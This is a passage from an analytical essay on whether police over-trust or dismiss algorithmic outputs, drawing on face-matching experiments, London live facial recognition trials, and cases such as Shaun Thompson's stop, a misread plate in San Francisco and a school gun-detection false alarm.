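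These are statements of intent, and people may tell an interviewer that they are more independent than they are. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin draw on fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court, where they found that staff resisted predictive algorithms by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Staff resented the algorithms partly because they feared losing skills and being monitored more closely by managers. An officer with those fears might resist even an accurate tool, so resistance does not show that officers had spotted errors in its predictions.

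Resistance does not necessarily improve decisions either. Brayne and Christin argue that the algorithms moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* notes that American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse.

Other fieldwork found officers more receptive. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes an officer who classified a young boy as a pickpocket because of what her screen displayed. It argues that a "suspect" label in a system tends to harden officers' suspicion, even when they know that police databases contain many errors. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports interviews with police and other public officials about a predictive tool. They denied that the tool was biased or treated evidence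 of bias as support for what they already did. One officer complained that police were criticised for responding to "what the data is telling us". These responses are consistent with selective adherence, but the interviews can't establish whether the software changed anyone's mind.

Los Angeles used PredPol for roughly ten years and stopped in spring 2020, after years of local opposition and national criticism, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Kent Police, which ran a prominent British trial of PredPol, did not renew its licence.

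### Do police blindly trust machines?

The claim that police blindly trust machines combines several beliefs, and the evidence for them differs.

Some officers have a high opinion of automated outputs. The Dutch officers rated even advice that went against their professional judgement above the midpoint of the trust scale, and the retired officers at Delft began with an average trust in predictive policing of 7.2 out of 10. But many of the British interviewees had a low opinion of similar tools, so trust depends on the officer and the product.

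Officers do sometimes act on outputs without checking them. Los Angeles officers often skip the verification their policy requires, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence that police have followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were responsible for overseeing and free to overrule. Chester Morris in Gunnison, however, had the dispatcher search twice, so he did not act blindly. His failure lay in what he did with the results. None of the three experiments with police or cadets measured how often officers look for contrary evidence before acting on a real alert. Face-comparison experiments and observations of live facial recognition in London come closer to measuring this.

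The experiments offer little support for the idea that officers defer to advice because it comes from a machine. Participants assessing teachers treated human and automated advice much alike, as did cadets identifying aircraft. An officer who would stop a car on the word of another department may stop it on a plate reader's alert for the same reason. If so, replacing the machine with a person would not reduce deference.

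The two closest comparisons suggest that police are less credulous than the public, contrary to what the claim implies, though neither involved serving police. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. At Delft, 75 per cent of the retired officers (nine people) described an analytical approach to the AI's recommendations, while 42 per cent of the public said they followed them directly.

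Police do sometimes rely on automated outputs too much, and they sometimes dismiss them. The more useful question is when they do which.

### When to expect deference and when dismissal

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase over-reliance, while accountability to other people reduced it. Another review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Little of this research involved police. The table combines these findings with the police studies and marks which points are still conjecture.

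| Condition | Expected response | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The officer has no prior opinion | Deference | Conjecture. Selten and colleagues chose scenarios on which officers had opinions |
| The task is complex or hard to see | Deference | Research outside policing; conjecture for police alerts |
| The officer has little time | Deference | Research outside policing; conjecture for police alerts |
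| The system is nearly always right | Deference | Research outside policing; conjecture for police alerts |
| The output contradicts the officer's experience | Dismissal | The Dutch experiment found lower trust; its effect on action is uncertain |
| The output repeats what the officer knows | Dismissal | Interviews by Sandhu and Fussey, mostly about intentions |
| The tool threatens the officer's skill or autonomy | Dismissal | Fieldwork by Brayne and Christin |
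| Ignoring the output costs the officer nothing | Dismissal | Conjecture |

If these conditions work as the table suggests, officers will treat alerts differently from patrol predictions. Officers can use what they know about a familiar estate to assess a burglary forecast, and can ignore it without anyone noticing. With a live face alert, they have to compare two unfamiliar faces before the stranger goes out of sight, which takes only seconds. The scepticism that researchers recorded about predictive policing is therefore weak evidence that officers will question face recognition alerts.

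High precision could also make a false alert harder to catch. At the Met's 2026 rate, an officer would handle about 170 alerts, on average, for each false one, and might work for months without seeing an error. That officer has good reason to trust the system and little practice at noticing its errors. Dispatchers in Roseville, where most plate alerts were misreads, see errors constantly and so have good reason to compare the characters, but they may come to dismiss a correct alert along with the misreads.

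## Can a human reviewer catch a wrong face match?

Police forces often answer concerns about wrong matches by saying that a trained person checks every match. In searches of the British national database, a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at a match before anyone acts on it. These checks help only if people can tell similar faces apart, and can still do so when they know the software has matched them. Psychologists have tested both abilities, mostly with members of the public.

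### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People can recognise a friend even in a poor photograph, because they have seen that face from many angles and in many kinds of light. With a stranger, they have to work out from two pictures whether a difference in, say, the jaw comes from the camera or means the pictures show two people. Ng's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (University of Glasgow, 2024), reviews experiments in which people often misidentified strangers in security-camera images but did much better with people they knew. In another experiment, participants sorted photographs of strangers into one pile per person and made more piles than there were people.

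People get about 10 to 20 per cent of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong even with good photographs, according to research reviewed in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). Error rates above 30 per cent are common with pictures closer to those that police and border staff use. Experience on the job does not reliably help. In one test, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' scores ranged from 57 to 95 per cent.

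### How a search selects look-alikes

A face search makes the reviewer's task harder because it removes the people anyone could rule out and leaves the reviewer to judge the closest look-alikes.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch wrong face matches. They ran four commercial face recognition programs on photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs of different people that the software had scored as highly similar. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person, without revealing the scores.

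The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the stranger pairs that would pass only a fairly loose threshold, which lets through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 such pairs. They wrongly accepted 21 per cent of the stranger pairs that would pass a much stricter threshold, which lets through between one in 100,000 and one in a million. They also missed a third of the genuine matches.

A stricter threshold still produces fewer mistakes overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would give reviewers 1,000 false matches, of which they would accept roughly 85. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would give them ten, of which they would accept about two. But the false matches that pass a strict threshold are also the ones people find most convincing, so a force cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors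 after it tightens the threshold.

The rates in police work could be higher or lower than these. The researchers chose the highest-scoring strangers in each range, which made the task harder than an average case. But the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike most security footage. A police database with millions of faces would also contain much closer look-alikes, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse with those.

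The choice of software also matters. The four programs were about equally accurate, but at the strictest setting volunteers accepted almost twice as large a share of false matches from one program as from another. A force that compares products only by their error rates would miss this difference.

People can catch some of the software's errors because they don't always confuse the same faces as the software does. For pairs of different people, Carragher and Hancock found only a weak correlation (−0.27) between the software's similarity scores and the share of participants who answered correctly. People easily told apart some pairs that the software scored as fairly similar. A reviewer may also notice a scar or tattoo that the software ignores.

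### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

The volunteers who compared those look-alikes did not know the software's result, but a police reviewer usually does. The software selects the possible matches the reviewer sees and often shows a score beside each one.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing an answer from a computer or another person changes how people judge a pair of faces. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, leaving out those who failed a check with celebrity faces. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from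 a computer or from another person. The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

| What volunteers were told | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers accepted more false matches when the label was "same" than when it was "different". The comparison with the unlabelled group is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

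Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates two possible causes of such a change. The label could have distracted people from the faces and so reduced their sensitivity, their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Or it could have moved their criterion, the amount of resemblance they required before saying "same". Sensitivity stayed about the same, but the criterion shifted in the direction of the label. A reviewer can therefore study two faces carefully and still accept a weaker resemblance because the software called them a match.

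A human label had almost exactly the same effect as a computer's, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). This result fits the experiments with teacher assessments and aircraft, where the source of advice also made little difference. It also casts doubt on the value of a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already accepted the match.

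### Help from accurate software

Randomly assigned labels are a harsh test, since real software is usually right. Carragher and Hancock therefore simulated accurate systems in five experiments with 608 people recruited online in the UK. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with the computer's verdict on screen. Control groups judged both sets without help. The researchers based the verdicts on real software that made no errors on these photographs, then changed a few verdicts to make them wrong.

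In the first experiment, advice from software that was right 97.6 per cent of the time raised participants' accuracy from 75 to 83 per cent. They had been told how accurate the software was, and would have scored much higher by copying its answers. Across the experiments, people with accurate software scored between 81 and 87 per cent, while the software alone scored between 90.5 and 97.6 per cent. Participants overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors.

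In the last experiment, one group used software that made mistakes only on face pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. People in this group scored 83 per cent, below the software's 90.5, although the researchers had expected the group to beat the software by correcting its obvious mistakes. The group's accuracy on these easy pairs fell when the software gave the wrong answer.

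Participants did not simply accept the computer's answers. When those answers were little better than guesses, participants were as accurate as they had been without help, even if they had been told only that the computer would be right on "most" trials. Adding a similarity value to the computer's answer made no measurable difference, although its two errors always had values close to its threshold, which could have warned participants to look harder.

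These experiments do not justify removing the reviewer and letting the software decide. Half the pairs were genuine matches, and the scores counted a missed match and a false match equally. A police reviewer who can only reject matches cannot add a false one, so even a mediocre reviewer will clear some of the innocent people whom the software identifies, but will also reject some culprits.

Reviewers in a hurry probably rely more on the software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

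### Scores and criminal records

Most of these experiments showed one pair of faces at a time, but in a retrospective search the reviewer may see several candidates, each with a score and personal details. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, simulated this task with 149 American adults recruited online. For each of two crimes, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates, then picked the culprit or answered "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates' photographs on the internet and presumed all the candidates innocent, so they counted every pick as an error.

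For one crime, the screen showed a "biometric confidence score" for each candidate, and for the other it showed a piece of background information. The researchers assigned the scores and the background information at random.

| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
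| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the suspect's when it had a high score, but they were not measurably more likely to choose that person. The criminal record did affect their choices, with about half choosing the candidate shown with one. Only 110 people picked someone in that task, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect of the score. The true share choosing the top-scoring candidate could be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent.

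There are other reasons for caution about the contrast between scores and records. The candidates with scores were all white and those with background information were all black, while most participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, which could have made participants more open to suggestion in the second task. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six simple statements about the candidates were true. Inattention may explain why a quarter of the picks in the second task went to a man who was supposedly in prison at the time.

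Participants were also very willing to pick someone. When the screen showed scores, 74 per cent chose an innocent man, and when it showed background information, 57 per cent did. The experiment had no version that showed neither, so it cannot establish how many of those errors the added details caused. The results do suggest that a list of candidates encourages people to choose the closest match even when none is good.

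The result for criminal records is more worrying for police, because many of the databases they search consist of custody photographs. A reviewer who sees a candidate's past convictions may believe that the faces look alike without realising that the convictions influenced that judgement. An investigator could legitimately consider a suspect's history later, but if it has already influenced the face comparison, the investigator will count it twice, once as background and once as part of the "match".

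### The first name on the list

The best evidence about ranked lists comes from fingerprint examination. Fingerprint software, like face recognition software, searches a database and ranks the closest candidates. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested 23 qualified examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Their team published the results in a journal in 2012.

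The examiners each compared 160 marks with lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints, making 55,200 comparisons in all. Most lists contained no matching print. In the rest, the researchers placed the matching print at or near the top or bottom.

Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list. Its position did not affect how often they missed it overall, but when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was lower down. They wrongly declared a match 49 times, mostly with the first or second print. Some of these errors were probably accidental clicks. The researchers removed every case in which an examiner had declared more than one match per list, which left 12 false identifications, still concentrated near the top. In a few of these, the correct print was further down the same list.

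Dror and Wertheim argue that this last group shows the effect of position, because an examiner judging only by similarity would have chosen the true match. This is not conclusive, because the researchers had moved the matching prints but left the other candidates in the software's order, so the wrong prints near the top were also the most similar ones. In a second experiment they shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 false identifications again clustered at the top. This strengthens their case, although the analysis of position combined shuffled and unshuffled lists. Changing the scores had less effect than changing the order.

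False identifications were rare in this experiment, at fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, so examiners were not simply accepting whatever came first. They had years of practice, had to reach a conclusion on every print, and thought the consequences were real. If a list's order can affect their attention, it could well affect that of a less specialised reviewer of faces.

### Do trained reviewers do better?

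Police can reasonably object that most of this evidence comes from amateurs. Participants in the American and British face experiments described so far were untrained members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals might take more care. They might also be under pressure to solve a case, which no volunteer felt.

Some professionals are better at comparing faces. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* distinguishes facial examiners, specialists who may give expert evidence in court, from facial reviewers, a more varied group who usually make quicker decisions. Research that Ng reviews found that examiners were slightly better than students, and the gap grew when they had longer to look. In another experiment, examiners were more cautious than students with poor images and made fewer false matches. Super-recognisers,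 people with an exceptional ability to remember and compare faces, also do better than the general public. A 2018 comparison of people and software got its most accurate results by combining the judgements of the best-performing group of people with the output of the best software.

The advantage is smaller when professionals review search results. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, in which commercial software found the eight faces closest to a probe image in a database of millions. Participants picked the right person in only 45 per cent of lists that included that person, and correctly rejected all eight faces in only 45 per cent of lists that didn't. Passport officers who used such software daily made errors on more than half the trials, as did students. Specialist facial examiners have done better on simulated searches, with error rates around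 30 per cent, according to Stewart and Kukucka. In a 2018 experiment, both experienced and inexperienced reviewers made more errors when the candidate list was longer.

People who compare faces more accurately on their own may still be swayed by the software's answer. To test this, Ng recruited 28 people through a professional association for face comparison and compared them with 28 novices of similar age and the same balance of men and women.

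 The professionals included 17 facial examiners, three facial reviewers and only two police investigators.

Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces, saw an AI system's answer for each pair, and could then change their own answer. The system was wrong on half the pairs, and participants knew only that its reliability was unknown.

| Final accuracy | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| AI system was right | 95.4% | 87.5% |
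| AI system was wrong | 71.8% | 68.2% |

The professionals were clearly more accurate than the novices when the system was right, but less than four percentage points more accurate when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. They had rated the system's advice as less trustworthy than the novices did, but their scepticism did little to stop them following it when it was wrong. The 24-point drop in their accuracy probably reflects both correct advice raising their scores and wrong advice lowering them. The system was also wrong half the time, far more often than any system a police force should be using, so the experiment cannot show how often professionals would miss the rarer errors of a good one.

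Super-recognisers might resist contextual bias better than other reviewers, but this is largely untested. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* warns that pressure to solve cases, or knowledge of a colleague's decision, could influence them too. Its authors knew of no earlier research on the question.

The person who checks a match may not be a specialist. According to a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training courses also have small and inconsistent benefits. To assess a force's claim that a "trained" person checks every match, readers need to know how that person scores on difficult pairs, including pairs the software has wrongly matched.

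### What a second look adds

The Maryland figures give a rough idea of how much a review helps. In the earlier example, the top candidate was the culprit in 40 of 100 searches and an innocent person in the other 60. If reviewers performed like the volunteers who saw no label, they would accept 28 of the 40 culprits and 11 of the 60 innocent people. If they performed like those who saw the label "same person", they would accept 29 culprits and 15 innocent people.

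Even the biased review is useful, because it removes 45 of the 60 wrong candidates. But about a third of the matches that reviewers accept would still be wrong, compared with 29 per cent if they had not seen the label. Most of these errors come from the difficulty of the task, and the label adds a few more. Specialist examiners would probably do better, while poor images and closer look-alikes would make the results worse.

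A reviewer's agreement is also weaker evidence when the reviewer has seen the software's answer, because the two judgements are not independent. If an investigator hears that the software found a match and a reviewer confirmed it, they may count this as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the reviewer's confidence came partly from the software.

Alternatively, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the software's, and the two could then be combined. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) studies ways for people and machines to work together on face recognition, and earlier research found that combining independent judgements can be more accurate than using either alone. Hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates would make police reviewers' judgements more independent. But reviewers would still know that the software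 had selected these faces, and would still be looking at the same two photographs the software compared. If an innocent person looks like the culprit, even a careful and unbiased reviewer may accept the match, and only information from outside the photographs can then reveal the mistake.

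## Acting on live alerts in the street

An officer who receives a live alert may have only a few seconds before the person walks out of sight, whereas a reviewer at a desk can study two photographs for as long as the case allows. The officer sometimes also has reason to fear that the person is armed. Officers may therefore act on an alert because ignoring a correct one could have serious consequences, as well as because they trust it or are following a procedure.

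### The presumption to intervene

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex researchers, studied the last six tests, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, by watching from the control room and talking to officers on the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes the intended procedure. Officers in the control room were supposed to compare a flagged passer-by's face with the watchlist photograph and accept the match only if it was more likely right than wrong. They would then radio a description to colleagues nearby, who would stop the person and check their identity.

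| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches the researchers analysed | 42 |
| Matches officers rejected | 16 |
| Matches officers judged credible enough to act on | 26 |
| People officers then lost in the crowd | 4 |
| People officers stopped | 22 |
| Stops of the wrong person | 14 |
| Stops of the right person | 8 |

The officers' review did some good: 19 per cent of the 42 matches proved correct, compared with 36 per cent of those that led to a stop. Nobody checked the identities of the people officers rejected or lost, so a few more matches may have been correct. But if officers had accepted only matches that were more likely right than wrong, they should have been right at least half the time. With so few stops, chance alone could produce a shortfall this large about one time in seven, so the count is weaker evidence than the researchers' observations of officers.

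Fussey and Murray observed a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop the person unless something clearly ruled the match out. Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding, to give themselves time to think and street officers a chance to keep the person in sight. Every time they did this, street officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room eventually rejected the match. At the last Romford test, when control-room officers disagreed, the practice was to intervene.

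Officers on the street at Romford also carried handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. The Met intended the devices partly as a second check. These officers never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. They made the decisive choice to intervene at least five times, which led to two arrests of wanted people and three stops of the wrong person. A second reviewer who can only reject matches reduces false matches, but these officers could also act on matches the control room had rejected.

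Officers' belief in the software explains some of this, especially early in the tests. They accepted the first seven matches they were in a position to act on, and six were wrong. Briefings told officers never to rely on an alert alone, but at one briefing an officer also described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Officers became less confident in the software and rejected more matches as the tests went on. However, they did not need to believe an alert to intervene when opinion was split or to radio ahead before reaching a decision.

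Acting quickly was sometimes the right choice. In Soho, one officer left the van to catch a passer-by while a colleague was concluding that the two faces differed too much in age. The passer-by was the wanted person, and the only correct match confirmed that day. An officer who waits for certainty may lose the chance to check. If the only harms are stopping innocent people and missing wanted ones, making 14 wrong stops to find eight wanted people is worthwhile when missing a wanted person is at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. Many people would accept that ratio if a stop meant a brief question, but fewer would if it meant a demand for fingerprints.

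Fussey and two other researchers later compared the London tests with trials in South Wales. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* reports that officers tended to agree with the software, especially when the similarity score was high, though some discounted alerts after a false one. The researchers argue that the software performs "a framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated", according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. An officer who receives an alert starts with the software's suggestion and has to find a reason to reject it, whereas an officer who recognises someone has already exercised some judgement.

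### What has changed since the trials

In all six tests the Met set the threshold at 0.55. It now uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Fussey and Murray recorded the score of every alert at Soho and Romford, which allows an estimate of the higher threshold's effect there. All nine stops of the wrong person followed scores of 0.60 or lower, so a threshold of 0.64 would have prevented them all, but it would also have missed five of the eight wanted people whom officers correctly identified. The estimate is rough because scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable.

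Nearly all the Met's alerts are now correct, so a presumption to intervene usually leads officers to the right person. The force says that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts, and that none of its 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. But officers can question someone at length without arresting them, so the lack of arrests does not show how readily officers accept that an alert is wrong.

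In June 2026 the Met announced that it would attach dozens of fixed cameras to street furniture in central London by the end of the year and monitor them remotely (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). By September it was pressing ahead in the West End, before Parliament had passed a dedicated law (IBTimes UK, *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout*, 2026). Remote reviewers will still face a problem that Fussey and Murray found in the trials. Reviewers had little time to decide when officers stood near the cameras, but officers who stood farther away were more likely to lose the person.

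### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people, to a photograph of his brother. The brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson later brought a High Court case, and the judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), records that officers doubted whether he was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson says his passport and bank cards did not satisfy them, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Computer Weekly reports that they held him for almost 30 minutes.

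Procedure is a more likely explanation for this stop than belief in the alert, because the officers had doubts from the start. In the earlier trials, officers could fingerprint anyone on the spot who showed no identity document, and could arrest anyone who refused. Caution about a man suspected of violence might justify approaching him, but it is a poor reason for continuing after he had produced a passport, unless the officers thought it was false.

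The legal basis for the threat is also doubtful. According to Computer Weekly, the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, so a flagged person may decline to answer questions. English law also requires an arresting officer to actually suspect the person, which is hard to reconcile with doubting that they are the person police want. No court has decided whether the officers treated Thompson lawfully, because the Met paid him a settlement and he withdrew that part of his claim.

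He and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, continued the case as a challenge to the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras, and so did not meet the legal standard that human rights require. The judges asked whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning ones that depend on an officer's will rather than on rules. Under this test, broad discretion is lawful if clear principles govern its use.

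On 21 April 2026 the court ruled for the Met. It concluded that the force's live facial recognition policy "does not authorize arbitrary decisionmaking" and contains adequate safeguards against abuse, according to the court's summary as reported by Courthouse News. In a passage quoted by LBC, it also found that people can foresee well enough what may happen if they travel through an area where the cameras are in use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, but the Met's policy set out both in enough detail.

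The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the ruling confirmed the force was using the technology "responsibly and with care". But the judges stressed that the case did not concern the merits of live facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is what officers should do when they doubt an alert. Thompson said he would appeal.

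### The roofer arrested in Harlesden

The day after the ruling, *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* (Starkey, 2026) reported the case of Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer. In October 2025 he left a meeting about a homelessness project in Harlesden, north-west London, and walked past a facial recognition van. Officers surrounded and handcuffed him, and accused him of stealing £300 of furniture from an Ikea store the previous February. They held him for 24 hours, according to Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026). Magistrates acquitted him in early 2026 after hearing that he had been running a support-group meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft.

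The evidence suggests that the live system correctly matched McMahon to a watchlist that wrongly included him, although headlines blamed the cameras. The Met's reply to the press discussed only retrospective facial recognition, which suggests that an earlier search, using a security-camera picture of the thief, had returned McMahon's photograph. Police would then have listed him as the suspect before the van's cameras matched him.

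Two other explanations fit less well. The live system might have matched McMahon to a picture of the thief, but Met watchlists consist mainly of custody photographs, and stills from security cameras are not accurate enough to use, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Or it might have confused him with another man on the list, as it did with Thompson, but then the Met would be wrong to say that none of its false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. A mistaken watchlist entry is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the force has not publicly explained how McMahon came to be on the list.

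If this account is correct, the officers in Harlesden had good reason to believe the alert, and the usual check of asking McMahon his name would have misled them by confirming that he was the man on the list. They could have found the mistake only by questioning the evidence that put him there, which officers can rarely do in the street. The Met would also count the alert as correct in its statistics, since the system matched the right face.

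### What a warning about a gun does

The alert about McMahon was for alleged theft. When officers are told that someone has a gun, they may have to decide whether to shoot before they can see what the person is holding. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the effect of such information in an experiment with 306 serving American officers in a firearms simulator (Taylor, 2020, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*).

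Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes an experiment in which each officer heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house. A third heard nothing more. The rest heard an update, chosen at random, that the man appeared to be either holding a gun or talking on a mobile phone. All the officers then faced a life-size video of a man with one hand in his jacket pocket, who suddenly pulled out an object and pointed it at them. The object was a phone for about half the officers and a gun for the rest.

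| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

A mistaken sentence from the dispatcher more than doubled the share of officers who shot an unarmed man, and an accurate one cut it by more than three-quarters. Every officer shot when the man produced a gun, whatever the dispatcher had said. Warning officers of a gun therefore could not increase the number of correct decisions to shoot, though it may have made them faster. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone shot much later when the man produced a gun, a delay that could get an officer killed.

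Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias under time pressure. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) quotes him as saying that officers interpreted the man's behaviour in light of what they had heard, rather than simply erring on the side of their own safety. If he is right, the false warning changed what officers thought they saw, so telling them to be sceptical might not help much once the man takes his hand out of his pocket.

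A dispatcher gave the warning, and nobody has repeated the experiment with an automated alert. The earlier experiments in which people treated human and automated advice much alike suggest that an automated alert would have a similar effect, and officers often hear about automated alerts from a dispatcher. The simulator also exaggerates the danger of an ordinary encounter, because the man always made a sudden movement that looked like drawing a gun. The experiment measures the effect of a false warning at such a moment, but not how often such moments occur.

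A message can also lose its qualifications when it is relayed. In November 2014 a caller in Cleveland, Ohio, reported someone pointing a pistol, but said the gun was "probably fake" and the person "probably a juvenile". The dispatcher passed on neither remark, according to research quoted in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch's *Use of Force Decision-Making Processes*. Within seconds of arriving, an officer fatally shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun.

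### A plate-reader stop in San Francisco

Police often respond to a stolen-car alert as though the driver may be armed, even though the alert contains no information about weapons. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. The resulting number belonged to a stolen grey truck (Green v. City and County of San Francisco, federal appeals court, 2014).

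The officers in the patrol car had a prisoner with them and could not follow Green, a 47-year-old woman. They had not read her plate themselves, and the camera's photograph was too blurred to read. They radioed the camera's reading to a dispatcher, who confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle. A sergeant heard the exchange, saw Green's car and pulled up behind it at a red light. He could have compared the whole plate with the number given over the radio, but he did not. He called for other officers, who pointed guns at Green, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They released her after a check of her actual plate showed that the car was hers.

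The sergeant believed the alert because he assumed the officers with the camera had verified it. The dispatcher had checked the number against the database, but a misread plate passes that check if the wrong number belongs to a stolen vehicle. Officers knew they were supposed to confirm a plate by eye before a stop, but nobody had made clear whether the officers who received the alert or the one who made the stop should do it, so each could reasonably think the other had.

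Police commonly draw their guns as a precaution when they think they are stopping a car thief, who may be armed or try to flee. But the precaution was only as reasonable as the belief behind it, and the sergeant could have safely checked that belief while the light was red. The sergeant was under little of the time pressure that partly excuses a hasty decision about a face in a crowd.

Better verification would have spared Green. In Gunnison, verification worked, but Chester Morris still drew his gun even though he no longer had evidence of danger.

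### The snack packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were eating crisps while they waited for a lift after American football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which scans images from about 7,000 of the county's school cameras, flagged a Doritos packet as a weapon. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives an official timeline.

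| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

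Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the teenagers' lawsuit, the software gave the packet a 90 per cent confidence score and Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the picture and passed it on. A second human check caught the error within two minutes, but armed officers still came.

Police came because the cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert's system but did not stop anyone from reporting it by other means. The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", but leaves the decision to call police to its safety office. That office had cancelled the alert, so it had no reason to call anyone. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland legal advocacy group, points out that the principal contacted the school's police officer independently. At least 11 minutes had passed since the cancellation.

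The report that reached officers on patrol described an armed person, without mentioning that this was a possible match from a camera or that three people had already dismissed it. Several officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched 16-year-old Taki Allen. The lawsuit says that an officer explained only afterwards, "it's the Omnilert." According to The Baltimore Banner, Allen had put the empty packet in his pocket, so reaching for it would have looked much like the movement in Taylor's video.

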